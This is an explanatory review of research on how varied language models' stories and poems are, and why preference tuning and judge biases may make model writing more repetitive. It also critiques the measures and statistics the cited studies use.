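Δ is how much more crowded the model's stories are than the human ones. With this similarity score, ρ equals the model's average cosine distance divided by the human average. A ρ of 1 means the model's stories are as varied as the human ones, and a ρ of 0.5 means they are half as far apart on average.

Azad and Baten used three prompts from WritingPrompts that asked for stories of about 100 words and had 87 human replies in total. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at a temperature of 1. For GPT-5.4, κ_A was about 0.89, compared with 0.70 for the human stories, so ρ was about 0.11/0.30, or 0.37. The researchers also reduced every story to a one-sentence synopsis and compared the synopses, to separate plot from prose. The last column gives the result of asking the model to write as people with 32 different combinations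 of personality traits.

| Model | ρ, full stories | ρ, plot synopses | ρ, full stories with personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Stories by all three models were much less diverse than those by people. The difference was smaller for the synopses, so some of the similarity was in the prose, but most of the difference remained. The stories were short enough for the encoder to process in full. However, the human baseline covers only three prompts, with 20 to 35 stories each, and its writers could read one another's replies.

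Personality instructions raised ρ considerably, and a higher temperature also raised it for all three models. In the triplet study, temperature hardly affected the preference-tuned models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies tested different models, and an average distance can rise even if the order of the distances stays the same. Azad and Baten didn't measure the quality of the more varied stories.

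They also estimate what crowding could cost a writer. If *X* other people use the same model and γ is the value of having a distinctive story, the cost is:

cost = γ × (1 − e^(−*X*Δ))

For GPT-5.4's stories, Δ is 0.186. With ten other users, the loss is already 84% of γ, and the model would have to improve the story by more than that to be worth using. The 84% figure assumes that Δ, a difference in average similarity, is also the rate at which one writer's story makes another's redundant. That is a strong assumption, and nothing in the experiment shows that readers would find stories redundant at that rate.

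The calculation also assumes that crowding in the model's stories carries over to stories by people who use it. Doshi and Hauser's writers took at most a few short ideas from GPT-4 and wrote the stories themselves, which probably preserved much of their own variety, whereas someone who publishes a model's story unchanged would add no variety. Azad and Baten acknowledge that editing and the writer's expertise can change the outcome, and they measured no stories that a person and a model wrote together.

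## How repetitive are the poems that models write?

Researchers can count more kinds of repetition in poems than in stories, because two poems can share a pair of rhyming words, a rhyme scheme or a metre (a pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables). A program can also check whether a poem follows the length rules of a fixed form such as the sonnet. Both poems and stories can share opening phrases, but three repeated words matter more in a haiku, where they make up about a quarter of the poem.

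To measure how repetitive models' poems are, Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated about 1.13 million poems in English. They paired each of 15 poetic forms with each of 248 topics, all taken from the archive of the Poetry Foundation, an American literary organisation. For each of the 3,720 pairs, 19 models each wrote a prompt asking for such a poem. Sixteen of those models then answered every prompt. These 16 had 3 to 32 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Using many differently worded prompts reduces the risk that one phrase in a request causes the repetition.

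### How many words two poems share

Matthews and Hamilton use the Jaccard overlap to measure how much vocabulary two poems share. It is the number of words that appear in both poems divided by the number that appear in either. They count each content word once per poem, however often it occurs, and leave out words such as "the" and "in".

For example, OLMo 3.1 32B wrote this haiku about prison: "Cold stone walls confine / Years stretch thin in silent cells / Hope whispers softly". From the same prompt, Llama 3.2 3B wrote: "Cold steel walls confine / Shadows dance upon the floor / Freedom's distant dream". The first has 12 content words and the second has 10. Both contain "cold", "walls" and "confine", so they share 3 of 19 different words, an overlap of 0.16.

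The researchers score a model by averaging the overlap between all pairs of its poems with the same form and topic. The average for haiku was 0.159, so two haiku by one model typically share about as many words as these two haiku by different models. Couplets had the lowest average, at 0.082, and the other forms fell between 0.10 and 0.136. Among the models, averages ranged from 0.096 for OLMo 3.1 32B to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen3 models. Two poems with 60 content words each would share about 10 words at the lower average and about 15 at the higher.

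Every model's poems scored higher for repeated wording than a baseline that mixed different models' poems on the same topic and in the same form. Switching models would therefore give a user somewhat more variety in wording.

The differences between forms are harder to interpret, because poem length affects the overlap. Haiku have so few words that one fewer shared word would have lowered the prison haiku's score to 0.10, and one more would have raised it to 0.22. Unequal lengths also lower the score. If all 10 content words of a short poem appear among the 100 in a longer one, the overlap is still only 0.10. Couplets may score low partly for this reason, if some are two lines long and others are long poems written in couplets.

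Matthews and Hamilton also give no overlap scores for human poems. Most people writing a haiku about prison would probably think of walls or cells, so without those scores we can't tell how much of the 0.159 comes from the topic.

### Favourite words, openings and titles

The models repeat some words much too often for the topics to explain. All 16 models used "light" in more than 40% of their poems, and the smallest Ministral 3 model used it in 65%. Each model also used at least one other word in a third or more of its poems, but these words varied from one model family to another. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and Qwen3 models used "world" in up to 63%.

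The researchers counted how often each three-word opening appeared across the poems. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS began 7.9% with "in the hush". Six of the most common openings were "beneath the" followed by "weight", "boughs", "moon's", "sky", "hush" or "oak". At least two model families used each of the most common openings, except for Gemma's, two of which mention dust motes.

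The models often added titles, although the prompts didn't ask for them. Eleven models used the title "The Weight of Light", which appeared on 1,219 poems, and seven of the ten most common titles began with "The Weight of". The choice of similarity score affects these counts less than it affects the overlap, and a reader of many poems would notice the repeated titles.

The differences between model families may come partly from sampling settings as well as training. Matthews and Hamilton used each model's default settings, and a model with a low default temperature would repeat the same words more often. They released the prompts but not the poems, because they didn't want to help models get better at poetry. Other researchers would have to generate new poems to check the counts.

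### A few rhymes account for much of the rhyming

To find rhymes, Matthews and Hamilton look up the last word of each line in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the sounds in English words. Two end words that rhyme form a pair, and "cat/hat" counts as the same pair as "hat/cat". Lines far apart may rhyme by accident, so the strictest count includes only rhymes between lines at most two apart.

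Under this rule, the models produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs. To see how evenly a model used them, the researchers ranked the pairs by the number of poems each occurred in. They then added up the shares, starting with the most common pair, and plotted the running total as a *concentration curve*, which rises steeply if a few pairs account for most of the rhymes. They did the same for content words and compared the models' poems with 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation.

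| Source | Share of word use from the top 1% of words | Share of rhymes from the top 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human poems | 24.9% | 11.9% |
| Least concentrated model | 46.3% (Gemma 3 4B and 12B) | 30.7% (Qwen3 30B) |
| Most concentrated model | 61.5% (Ministral 3 3B) | 49.8% (Gemma 3 4B) |

Gemma 3 27B had the most rhyme pairs, and the most common 1% of them, about 200 pairs, supplied at least 30.7% of its rhymes. Gemma 3 4B is among the least concentrated models in word use but the most concentrated in rhyme.

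The comparison with human poems probably exaggerates the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the human collection contains only 1,442. In a small collection, many rhymes occur only once, so the most common 1% can't account for much of the total. In a larger collection, common rhymes have more chances to recur and there are more rare ones, so the top 1% includes more pairs. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model and recalculating the shares would remove this effect.

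Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge the difference in size and point out that the human poems don't match the models' poems in form or topic. They also expect published poems to be more inventive than most human poetry. The dictionary also misses slant rhymes, such as "home" and "stone", and words it doesn't list. If human poets use slant rhymes more than models do, the count misses more of the variety in human poems.

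### What a model can write and what it usually writes

Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because, they argue, the models have a large range of words and rhymes but seldom use most of it. Even Qwen3 4B, which rhymed the fewest different words, rhymed 3,794. Larger models tended to rhyme more words (a correlation of 0.77). The share of a model's vocabulary that it rhymed was less strongly correlated with size (0.47), and that correlation was not statistically significant.

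If a model couldn't produce varied rhymes, it would need more training, but if it only gives them low probabilities, different sampling or prompts might make them more common. Still, a user who asks for one poem will almost never see a rhyme that turns up once in 70,000 poems.

The range also partly reflects the sample size and errors. Some words that only one model family used were mistakes, such as "unwavsystem", apparently a corruption of "unwav'ring". Words that only Ministral models used made up 35% of their vocabulary, largely because those models often included French. Such words make a model's range look wider without making its English poems more inventive.

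Matthews and Hamilton advise users to make specific requests, and say that output comes close to human diversity when prompts are especially rare or unusual. They report no scores comparing poems from unusual prompts with human poems, so this remains a suggestion.

### Metre, stanzas and rhyme schemes

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) measured metre and checked whether poems followed the requested form, which Matthews and Hamilton didn't do, though it tested an earlier generation of models. Walsh et al. asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,880 poems each, in 24 forms and styles, and compared them with about 3,700 human poems from the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets.

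Metre is hard to measure automatically because the same word can be stressed in one place and unstressed in another. In Tennyson's line "I cannot rest from travel: I will drink", the first "I" is unstressed and the second is stressed. The researchers therefore labelled the metre by hand in a sample of 426 poems. They looked especially for iambic metre, in which an unstressed syllable comes before each stressed one.

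| Feature | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Poems with at least one rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Mainly iambic metre | Just under 40% | Almost 74% | About 53% |

The human poems had a similar mix of forms but not in equal numbers, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the models sometimes wrote in their usual style instead of the requested form. When asked for a limerick, which should have five lines, GPT-4 once wrote five four-line stanzas in mostly iambic metre. It also used "echo" or "whisper" in 75% of its poems.

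Following a form well can reduce diversity. GPT-4's sonnets almost always had exactly 14 lines, whereas some human poets deliberately broke the 14-line rule. One 15-line human sonnet ends by calling its last line a rebellion. GPT-4 would score higher on adherence to form, even though the human poems are more varied.

A model can also be less varied than people because it rhymes too little. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, trained 36 models to write four-line poems in English or German. They sampled 1,000 poems from each model and compared the mix of rhyme schemes with that of the human training poems. Fewer than 15% of the human poems had no rhymes, but the share was clearly higher for most of the models.

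To compare the two mixes, Chen and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. In its usual form, with *p* as the human share of a scheme and *q* as the model's share, it is:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), added up over all the schemes

A value of 0 means the two mixes are identical. Suppose people wrote half their poems in ABAB and half in AABB, while a model wrote 90% in ABAB and 10% in AABB. The divergence would be 0.51, but a simple rhyme rate would show no difference because every poem rhymed.

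Some of the models were trained on poems labelled for rhyme and metre, and generated such labels before writing. In English, their average divergence was 0.79, against 0.94 for models without labels. Generating labels first may therefore help a model produce a wider range of forms.

None of the 36 models matched the human poems for variety in meaning, which Chen and colleagues measured by the embedding similarity between each poem and its nearest neighbour. Some of the models were based on GPT-2 and had never been through preference tuning, so preference tuning isn't the only reason models write less varied poems than people. The English model that came closest to human variety, SA, did badly in a small test of quality, where an annotator judged 11 of its 12 English poems the worst in a set of four.

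### Comparing base and tuned models

Matthews and Hamilton tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether post-training caused the repetition. In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) compared how often the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 rhymed. He gave both models the first five lines of historical poems to complete, and filtered out completions that seemed to reproduce the originals from memory. When the originals were by postwar poets, the tuned model's completions rhymed about 60% of the time and the base model's about 10%. Only 4% of the human-written postwar poems in his collection rhymed.

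The software counted a poem as rhyming if at least four lines in ten rhymed. In a check against human labels, 88% of the poems it marked as rhyming did rhyme, and it found 90% of the poems that rhymed. Its error rates are too low to explain a difference of 50 percentage points.

Heuser also found little evidence that rhyming poems were overrepresented in training data, which makes post-training a more plausible cause of the excess rhyme. But the tuned version rhymed more than the base version for every historical period, including periods when most human poems rhymed. The base version may therefore have been worse at sustaining a rhyme, as well as less likely to attempt one.

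A high rhyme rate also doesn't necessarily mean low diversity. If 60% of the poems in one set rhyme and only 10% in another do, the second set is more uniform in its use of rhyme, because 90% of its poems don't rhyme. Heuser's result is better evidence that post-training moved the model away from how postwar poets write than that it made the model's poems more alike.

He found the same tendency to rhyme in nine tuned models when he asked for poems directly. With no instruction about form, 93% to 99% of their poems rhymed. When the prompt asked for unrhymed verse, an average of 53% still rhymed, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. This suggests that prompting can't always restore the missing variety.

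West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had readers judge poems by base and tuned models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions each supplied five four-line poems on each of four topics. Readers compared pairs of poems on the same topic, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one and wrote the overall favourite on only one topic.

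These contests pick the best poem out of 15, so they don't measure how much one model's poems differ from each other. The mix of poems may have helped the base model, because ten of the 15 came from tuned models. In the printed examples about coffee, both poems from tuned models mention its aroma in the first line, while the base model's poem starts with adenosine, a chemical in the brain. A poem about brain chemistry would seem less original if several others in the set were also about it.

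## Why do some studies find that preference tuning raises diversity?

Studies that report more diversity after preference tuning usually measure something different from those that report less. Some count variety only among good outputs, so a model can improve its score just by writing fewer bad stories. Others measure novelty by comparing each text with existing writing instead of with the model's other texts.

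### Counting only acceptable outputs

The strongest contrary result comes from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They point out that random tokens are as diverse as text can be, and useless. Their measure, *effective semantic diversity*, therefore counts only outputs that pass a test of quality:

effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among the acceptable outputs / number of all outputs

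Suppose two models each write ten stories from the same prompt. Model A uses a different plot each time, but only three of its stories are acceptable. Model B writes nine acceptable stories using five plots, which appear three, two, two, one and one times. Its tenth story is poor and uses a sixth plot.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Different plots among all ten stories | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
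| Effective semantic diversity | 3/10 = 0.3 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Pairs of acceptable stories with different plots | 3/3 = 1.0 | 31/36 = 0.86 |

Model A is more diverse across all ten stories, but Model B has more distinct plots among the acceptable ones, five compared with three. Model B's acceptable stories still repeat plots more often than Model A's, as the last row shows.

The last row uses pairs because dividing the number of plots by the number of acceptable stories would be unfair to Model B. A model with more acceptable stories has more chances to repeat a plot. Shypula and colleagues encountered this problem and switched to comparing pairs when the number of acceptable outputs varied.

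### The results for stories

Shypula and colleagues tested 19 versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 100 prompts from WritingPrompts. These versions included the Tulu models, which another team post-trained from Llama and released at several stages.

Stories have no objective test of acceptability, so GPT-4.1 mini scored each one on six criteria, including readability, plot and originality. It also scored how similar pairs of stories were in their themes, ideas and emotional content. With both scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, the score for a pair of stories is:

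quality of *a* × quality of *b* × (1 − similarity of *a* and *b*)

This version has no pass mark, so a weak story just counts for less. Quality has a large effect because it enters the formula twice. If the quality of every story rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the model could lose more than half of its raw diversity (the part in brackets) without lowering its score.

The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. A positive number means the later stage scored higher.

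| Comparison | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to SFT | 2.19 | −2.61 | 1.66 |
| SFT to DPO | 1.52 | −1.61 | 0.96 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning | 5.79 | −4.67 | 2.76 |

These results are consistent with the studies that found a loss. Raw diversity fell in all three comparisons, but effective diversity rose because quality improved enough to make up for it. Because of the same weighting, larger models had higher effective diversity than smaller ones despite slightly lower raw diversity.

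However, the paper's effect sizes for preference tuning are hard to reconcile with its printed scores for each model. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning uses nine pairs, from three reinforcement-learning models with three kinds of prompt each. In the printed scores, effective diversity rose in only four pairs, and the average change across all nine was a fall of 0.65 points on a 100-point scale. Yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.008, which would require at least eight of the nine pairs to move in the same direction. The printed scores barely changed on average from SFT to DPO.

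In the printed scores, SFT models do score higher than their base models, by almost 8 points on average. But Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct models scored below their base models with all three kinds of prompt, at both sizes tested.

The scores for Tulu 3 70B show how much the prompt matters. The first three columns of numbers come from a prompt without examples, while the last column comes from one with two worked examples and a reasoning step.

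| Version | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective diversity | Effective diversity with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 | 17.8 |
| After SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| After DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 19.6 |

Without examples in the prompt, the SFT version has the highest effective diversity and the version after reinforcement learning has the lowest. With examples, the SFT version has the lowest and the DPO version has the highest. Someone who tried only one of these prompts could therefore have concluded that preference tuning raises diversity or that it lowers it, depending on the prompt.

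Shypula and colleagues also tested ten creative-writing prompts from another collection. Preference-tuned models as a group again had higher effective diversity than SFT models, with an effect size of 0.62. The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning alone was not statistically significant.

They also report that preference tuning increased lexical diversity in stories, with an effect size of 3.60 for reinforcement learning compared with SFT. The printed scores rose from about 98.7 to 98.9 out of 100. The measure was EAD for four-word sequences, and two stories rarely share many of those, so every model scored close to the maximum. Even a larger rise wouldn't have shown that the stories differed more in meaning, since Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD can rise while stories become more similar in meaning.

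### More duplicates among working programs

The evidence on computer programs is easier to check because it doesn't rely on a model to judge the outputs. Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify a program's input but not what the program should do with it. They drew 32 programs per task from each model and ran them on a set of test inputs. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results.

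Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models here too (effect size 0.77). But among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates (effect size −1.31). Like Model B, they repeated themselves more but also produced more usable outputs. The paper reports no equivalent check for stories, so it's unclear whether the good stories also became more alike.

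The code scores are flawed because the formula for pairs counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program five times and five invalid ones would score 25/45, or 0.56, despite producing only one distinct valid program. The printed scores seem to include such pairs. In one test, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 16.0 for effective diversity, although only 11.9% of its programs were valid. Some of the measured gain in diversity may therefore reflect a higher share of valid programs. The check on valid programs alone avoids this problem, and so does the formula for stories, where a poor story lowers the score of every pair it belongs to.

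### Novelty is not diversity

A text is *novel* if it differs from what people have already written, whereas a set of texts is *diverse* if its members differ from each other. If a model writes one highly original poem and then repeats it fifty times, every copy is novel, but the set has no diversity. Fifty opening lines copied from fifty different books would be diverse but not novel.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measure novelty with a score they call the *Creativity Index*. It estimates how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. The calculation works as follows:

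1. Choose a minimum phrase length, *L*.
2. Find every phrase in the text with at least *L* words that also occurs in a reference collection. Lu and colleagues used RedPajama, which contains 900 million web documents.
3. Calculate the share of the text's words that don't belong to any of those phrases. This is the text's *L-uniqueness*.
4. Repeat for a range of values of *L* and add up the results.

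Suppose the first six words of a ten-word line also occur together on the web, and nothing else in the line matches. For minimum match lengths of five and six words, the other four words are unique, so L-uniqueness is 0.4. For a minimum of seven, nothing matches, so L-uniqueness is 1.0. The line's score over these three lengths is the sum, 1.8. If only the first five words had matched, the score would have been 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.

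Lu and colleagues had base and RLHF versions of GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo continue the opening sentence of a published novel. On average, the index was 30.1% lower after RLHF when only exact matches counted, but only 8.9% lower when close paraphrases also counted. The researchers suggest that RLHF taught the models a style that people prefer, which would affect wording more than content.

They describe this as a decline in the diversity of the models' wording, but the index doesn't measure that, because it never compares outputs from the same model. A model that relies more on stock phrases may well write more uniform stories, but it could also take different stock phrases from different sources.

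Another experiment by Lu and colleagues provides some evidence about similarity between models. GPT-4's training data was newer than RedPajama, so they used text by three other models as the reference collection instead. Human novels scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's continuations, so GPT-4 shared more phrases with the other models' text than the human writers did.

Thennal D K and Hatzel report that *Measuring LLM Novelty* (Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) used a similar score based on unseen word sequences and found that post-training raised novelty above the average human baseline. The choice of human writers could explain part of the disagreement about how models compare with people, since Lu and colleagues chose published authors and famous speakers. It can't explain why post-training lowered novelty in one study and raised it in the other, because comparing models before and after post-training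 doesn't involve human writing.

Novelty in word sequences is also a doubtful measure of creativity. Thennal D K and Hatzel cite two papers, Saakyan and colleagues (2025) and *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2026), that warn against using it this way because it doesn't match experts' assessments. The two could diverge because a garbled phrase counts as novel if it is unlikely to appear anywhere on the web, while a writer can tell an unusual story in ordinary phrases.

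### How to test a diversity measure

When two measures disagree, researchers can use Tevet and Berant's benchmark to find out which one detects the kind of variety they care about. Khoriaty and colleagues report how several measures score on the benchmark.

Researchers first need sets of texts whose diversity they already know. Tevet and Berant produced these in two ways:

- In the *content test*, a high-diversity set contains a crowd worker's five different continuations of a text, and a low-diversity set contains five paraphrases of one of them.
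- In the *temperature test*, a model writes the sets at various temperatures. A higher temperature should produce a more diverse set.

The researchers then calculate the measure for every set without using the labels. For the content test, they report how many sets the best single cutoff sorts correctly, compared with about half for guessing. For the temperature test, they calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the sets in the same order as their temperatures. They can also ask people to rate the sets and compare the ratings with the measure, as Stasaski and Hearst did for chat replies.

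The table compares distinct-n, which counts word sequences, with SentBERT, which compares embeddings. The content results come from about 200 sets per task.

| Task | Temperature, distinct-n | Temperature, SentBERT | Content, distinct-n | Content, SentBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a prompt | 0.92 | 0.75 | 67.5% | 81.5% |
| Replying in a conversation | 0.89 | 0.80 | 67.7% | 79.1% |
| Ending a story | 0.76 | 0.65 | 77.2% | 89.6% |

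Distinct-n was better at detecting differences in temperature in all three tasks, while SentBERT was better at detecting differences in content. Temperature directly changes how varied a model's word choices are, so a measure based on word counts should respond to it. Khoriaty and colleagues doubt that temperature corresponds to meaningful variety, and they cite other research that found only a weak link between temperature and creativity. The content test is much more relevant to the problem of repeated plots.

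SentBERT still got about one in ten of the story sets wrong. Shypula and colleagues report that Tevet and Berant found measures of this type did worse than human judges. Khoriaty and colleagues took the scores for both measures in the table from Tevet and Berant's published data, so their results aren't an independent retest of either measure.

Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the content test. The low-diversity sets often paraphrase a specific, dramatic ending, which is harder for a language model to predict than a typical continuation. Measures that rely on predictability, including their own, may therefore overstate the diversity of these sets.

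The content test also can't show whether a measure compares base models and assistants fairly. It uses only short texts written by people, whereas a base model may produce a mixture of good stories, digressions and gibberish. Shypula and colleagues warn that sentence encoders may not handle such mixtures well because they learned mainly from human writing. In their tests on code, a base model scored as the most diverse by embedding distance even though very few of its programs worked.

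### Choices that can reverse a result

The level of the *quality bar* can change the ranking even if everyone agrees that quality should count. If a lower bar admitted four more of Model A's stories, its effective diversity would be 0.7. Model B couldn't get above 0.6, even if its tenth story also passed. A low bar mainly removes incoherent text, but a high one may also remove coherent stories in a style that the judge dislikes, so the choice of judge matters too. Thennal D K and Hatzel note that *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* found direct judgments of creativity in model-written text to be inconsistent and prone to error, and originality was one of the six criteria that GPT-4.1 mini scored. Reporting quality, raw diversity and diversity among acceptable outputs separately would show which of them produced the result.

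The best *temperature* for a base model may differ from the best one for an assistant, so testing both at a single temperature could favor one of them. In Shypula and colleagues' code tests, effective diversity was low at very low temperatures, where programs repeated, and at very high ones, where they stopped working. Testing each model over a range of temperatures would allow a comparison at equal quality.

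The *chat template*, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins, can affect a comparison with the base model. A base model hasn't learned to use it, so Khoriaty and colleagues gave their base model the plain prompt and used the template for the later checkpoints. This is sensible, but the drop from the base model to SFT then includes any effect of the formatting. A researcher could measure this effect by also giving the SFT model the plain prompt.

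The *number of outputs* affects any score that divides the number of different plots by the number of stories. If a model uses five plots equally often, five stories will contain 3.4 different plots on average, for a score of 0.67. Fifty stories will almost certainly contain all five plots, for a score of 0.10. The share of pairs with different plots avoids this problem because it averages 0.8 for any number of stories.

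Matching outputs by length removes one bias but can introduce another. Khoriaty and colleagues lost 111 of their 300 prompts in this matching because some of the outputs were too short, so their results may not apply to requests for short answers, including some very short poems.

The same model can look close to people or far behind them depending on the *human baseline*, the human writing it is compared with. Lu and colleagues found that human writers scored 52.2% higher than models on novels, 31.1% higher on poems and 115.3% higher on speeches. Scores also varied among human works. Classic novels scored 21.6% higher than popular young adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*. Comparing a model with famous authors shows how far it is from exceptional writing, which may differ from what its users would have written themselves.

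Finally, the *unit of statistical inference* determines how certain a result appears. A researcher who draws 32 stories for each of 100 prompts has 3,200 stories and 49,600 pairs of stories that share a prompt. These pairs aren't independent, because each story belongs to 31 of them and one unusual prompt can affect all 496 of its pairs. Per-prompt diversity gives one score per prompt, or only 100 observations. Khoriaty and colleagues handled this correctly by comparing two checkpoints' scores on the same prompts.

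Even a proper test across prompts supports conclusions only about the models it includes, so a claim about preference tuning in general needs many separately trained models. Shypula and colleagues suited their analysis to this broader question by averaging over prompts and then comparing models, but their nine comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning involve only two SFT models. Lu and colleagues report a p-value of about one in a trillion for the effect of RLHF, apparently by treating individual texts as observations, but those texts came from only three pairs of models.

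## Does optimising for a judge's score cause the loss?

Optimising for a judge's score can make a model's stories more alike, even though the judge scores them one at a time. The size of the effect depends on how the judge scores equally good stories. If it gives them equal scores, training doesn't change which of them the model writes most often. If it scores the familiar ones slightly higher, training can make the model strongly favour them.

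### The best model for a given judge

When developers train a model on a judge's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let π_ref(*y*) be the starting model's probability of writing output *y*, π(*y*) the trained model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the judge's score. For each prompt, training tries to maximise:

average of *r*(*y*) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

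The average is over the trained model's own outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the divergence that Chen and colleagues used to compare rhyme schemes, here Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)). The model that does best, π*, has the following probabilities, where *Z* is the number that makes them add up to one:

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

We can check this by solving the formula for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β ln *Z* − β × KL(π, π*). Training can't change the first term, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, but it trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

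If four plots get the same score, the exponential is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities don't change. But if one plot scores 0.2 higher than another and β is 0.1, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A judge with any consistent preference, such as for hopeful endings, could therefore make a model's plots less varied.

### How a slight preference for the familiar adds up

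Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the NoveltyBench team), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters have a *typicality bias*, meaning they favour familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. They cite psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

They write the judge's score as the output's real quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

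*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α ln π_ref(*y*)

The starting model's log-probability serves as the measure of familiarity, because a model trained on a huge collection of text gives common text a high probability. A larger α means a stronger bias. Substituting this score into the formula for the best model gives:

π*(*y*) is proportional to π_ref(*y*)^γ × e^(*r*_true(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good outputs, only the first factor varies. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the likely outputs become even more likely. A temperature below 1 has a similar effect, but on each token as the model writes rather than on whole outputs.

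Suppose a model can write four equally good plots, and α is twice β, so γ is 3:

| Plot | Starting probability | Cubed | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The chance that two users get the same plot, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 0.30 to 0.49, and the stories are no better. A judge that scored unfamiliar text higher would have the opposite effect. With γ at 0.5, the probabilities would be about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16, and the chance of a match would fall from 0.30 to 0.26.

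Collecting more preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because a larger sample only measures the raters' bias more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that even a reward that captures people's preferences perfectly can favour conventional answers.

The example treats each plot as a single output, but a real plot can be told in many ways. Sharpening favours the most probable texts, and these don't necessarily have the most common plot. Suppose the model spreads plot A's probability of 0.4 evenly over 1,000 versions and plot D's 0.1 evenly over ten. Each version of D is then more probable than each version of A, so cubing the probabilities of the versions makes D far more common than A.

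The formula also describes the best possible model, which real training may not reach. Under the formula, a stronger penalty should preserve diversity, but Kirk and colleagues found lower per-prompt diversity when they strengthened the penalty on summaries. Because preference tuning normally starts from the SFT model, typicality bias can sharpen only the distribution left after SFT.

### Do human raters favour familiar text?

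Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

The answer that a base model rated as more probable was more likely to win. The estimate of α, which measures this effect, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Each increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities raised the more probable answer's odds of winning by 42% to 47%. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

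In four more preference datasets, base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one about 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. These comparisons didn't adjust for correctness, so some answers may have been preferred because they were more correct, not because they were more probable.

The HelpSteer test has a milder form of this problem, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or tone. A muddled answer is likely to be both less helpful and less probable. The analysis didn't adjust for length, which could also matter because later words are easier to predict and raters may prefer fuller answers.

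None of the datasets is a collection of stories or poems. The favourite words Hamilton and Mimno identified were more common in the DPO stories than in the SFT ones, but without counts for the rejected stories, we can't tell what raters favoured.

It's also hard to apply the measured bias to the four plots, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole text, while the estimates of α come from log-probabilities averaged per token. Suppose two 500-token stories differ only in plot, and the starting model gives one plot four times the probability of the other. Their log-probabilities differ by ln 4, or 1.39, which is less than 0.003 per token. With α at 0.57, this adds about 0.0016 to the score of the more common plot. With β at 0.1, that raises its odds from 4:1 to only about 4.06:1, whereas an exponent of 3 would raise them to 64:1.

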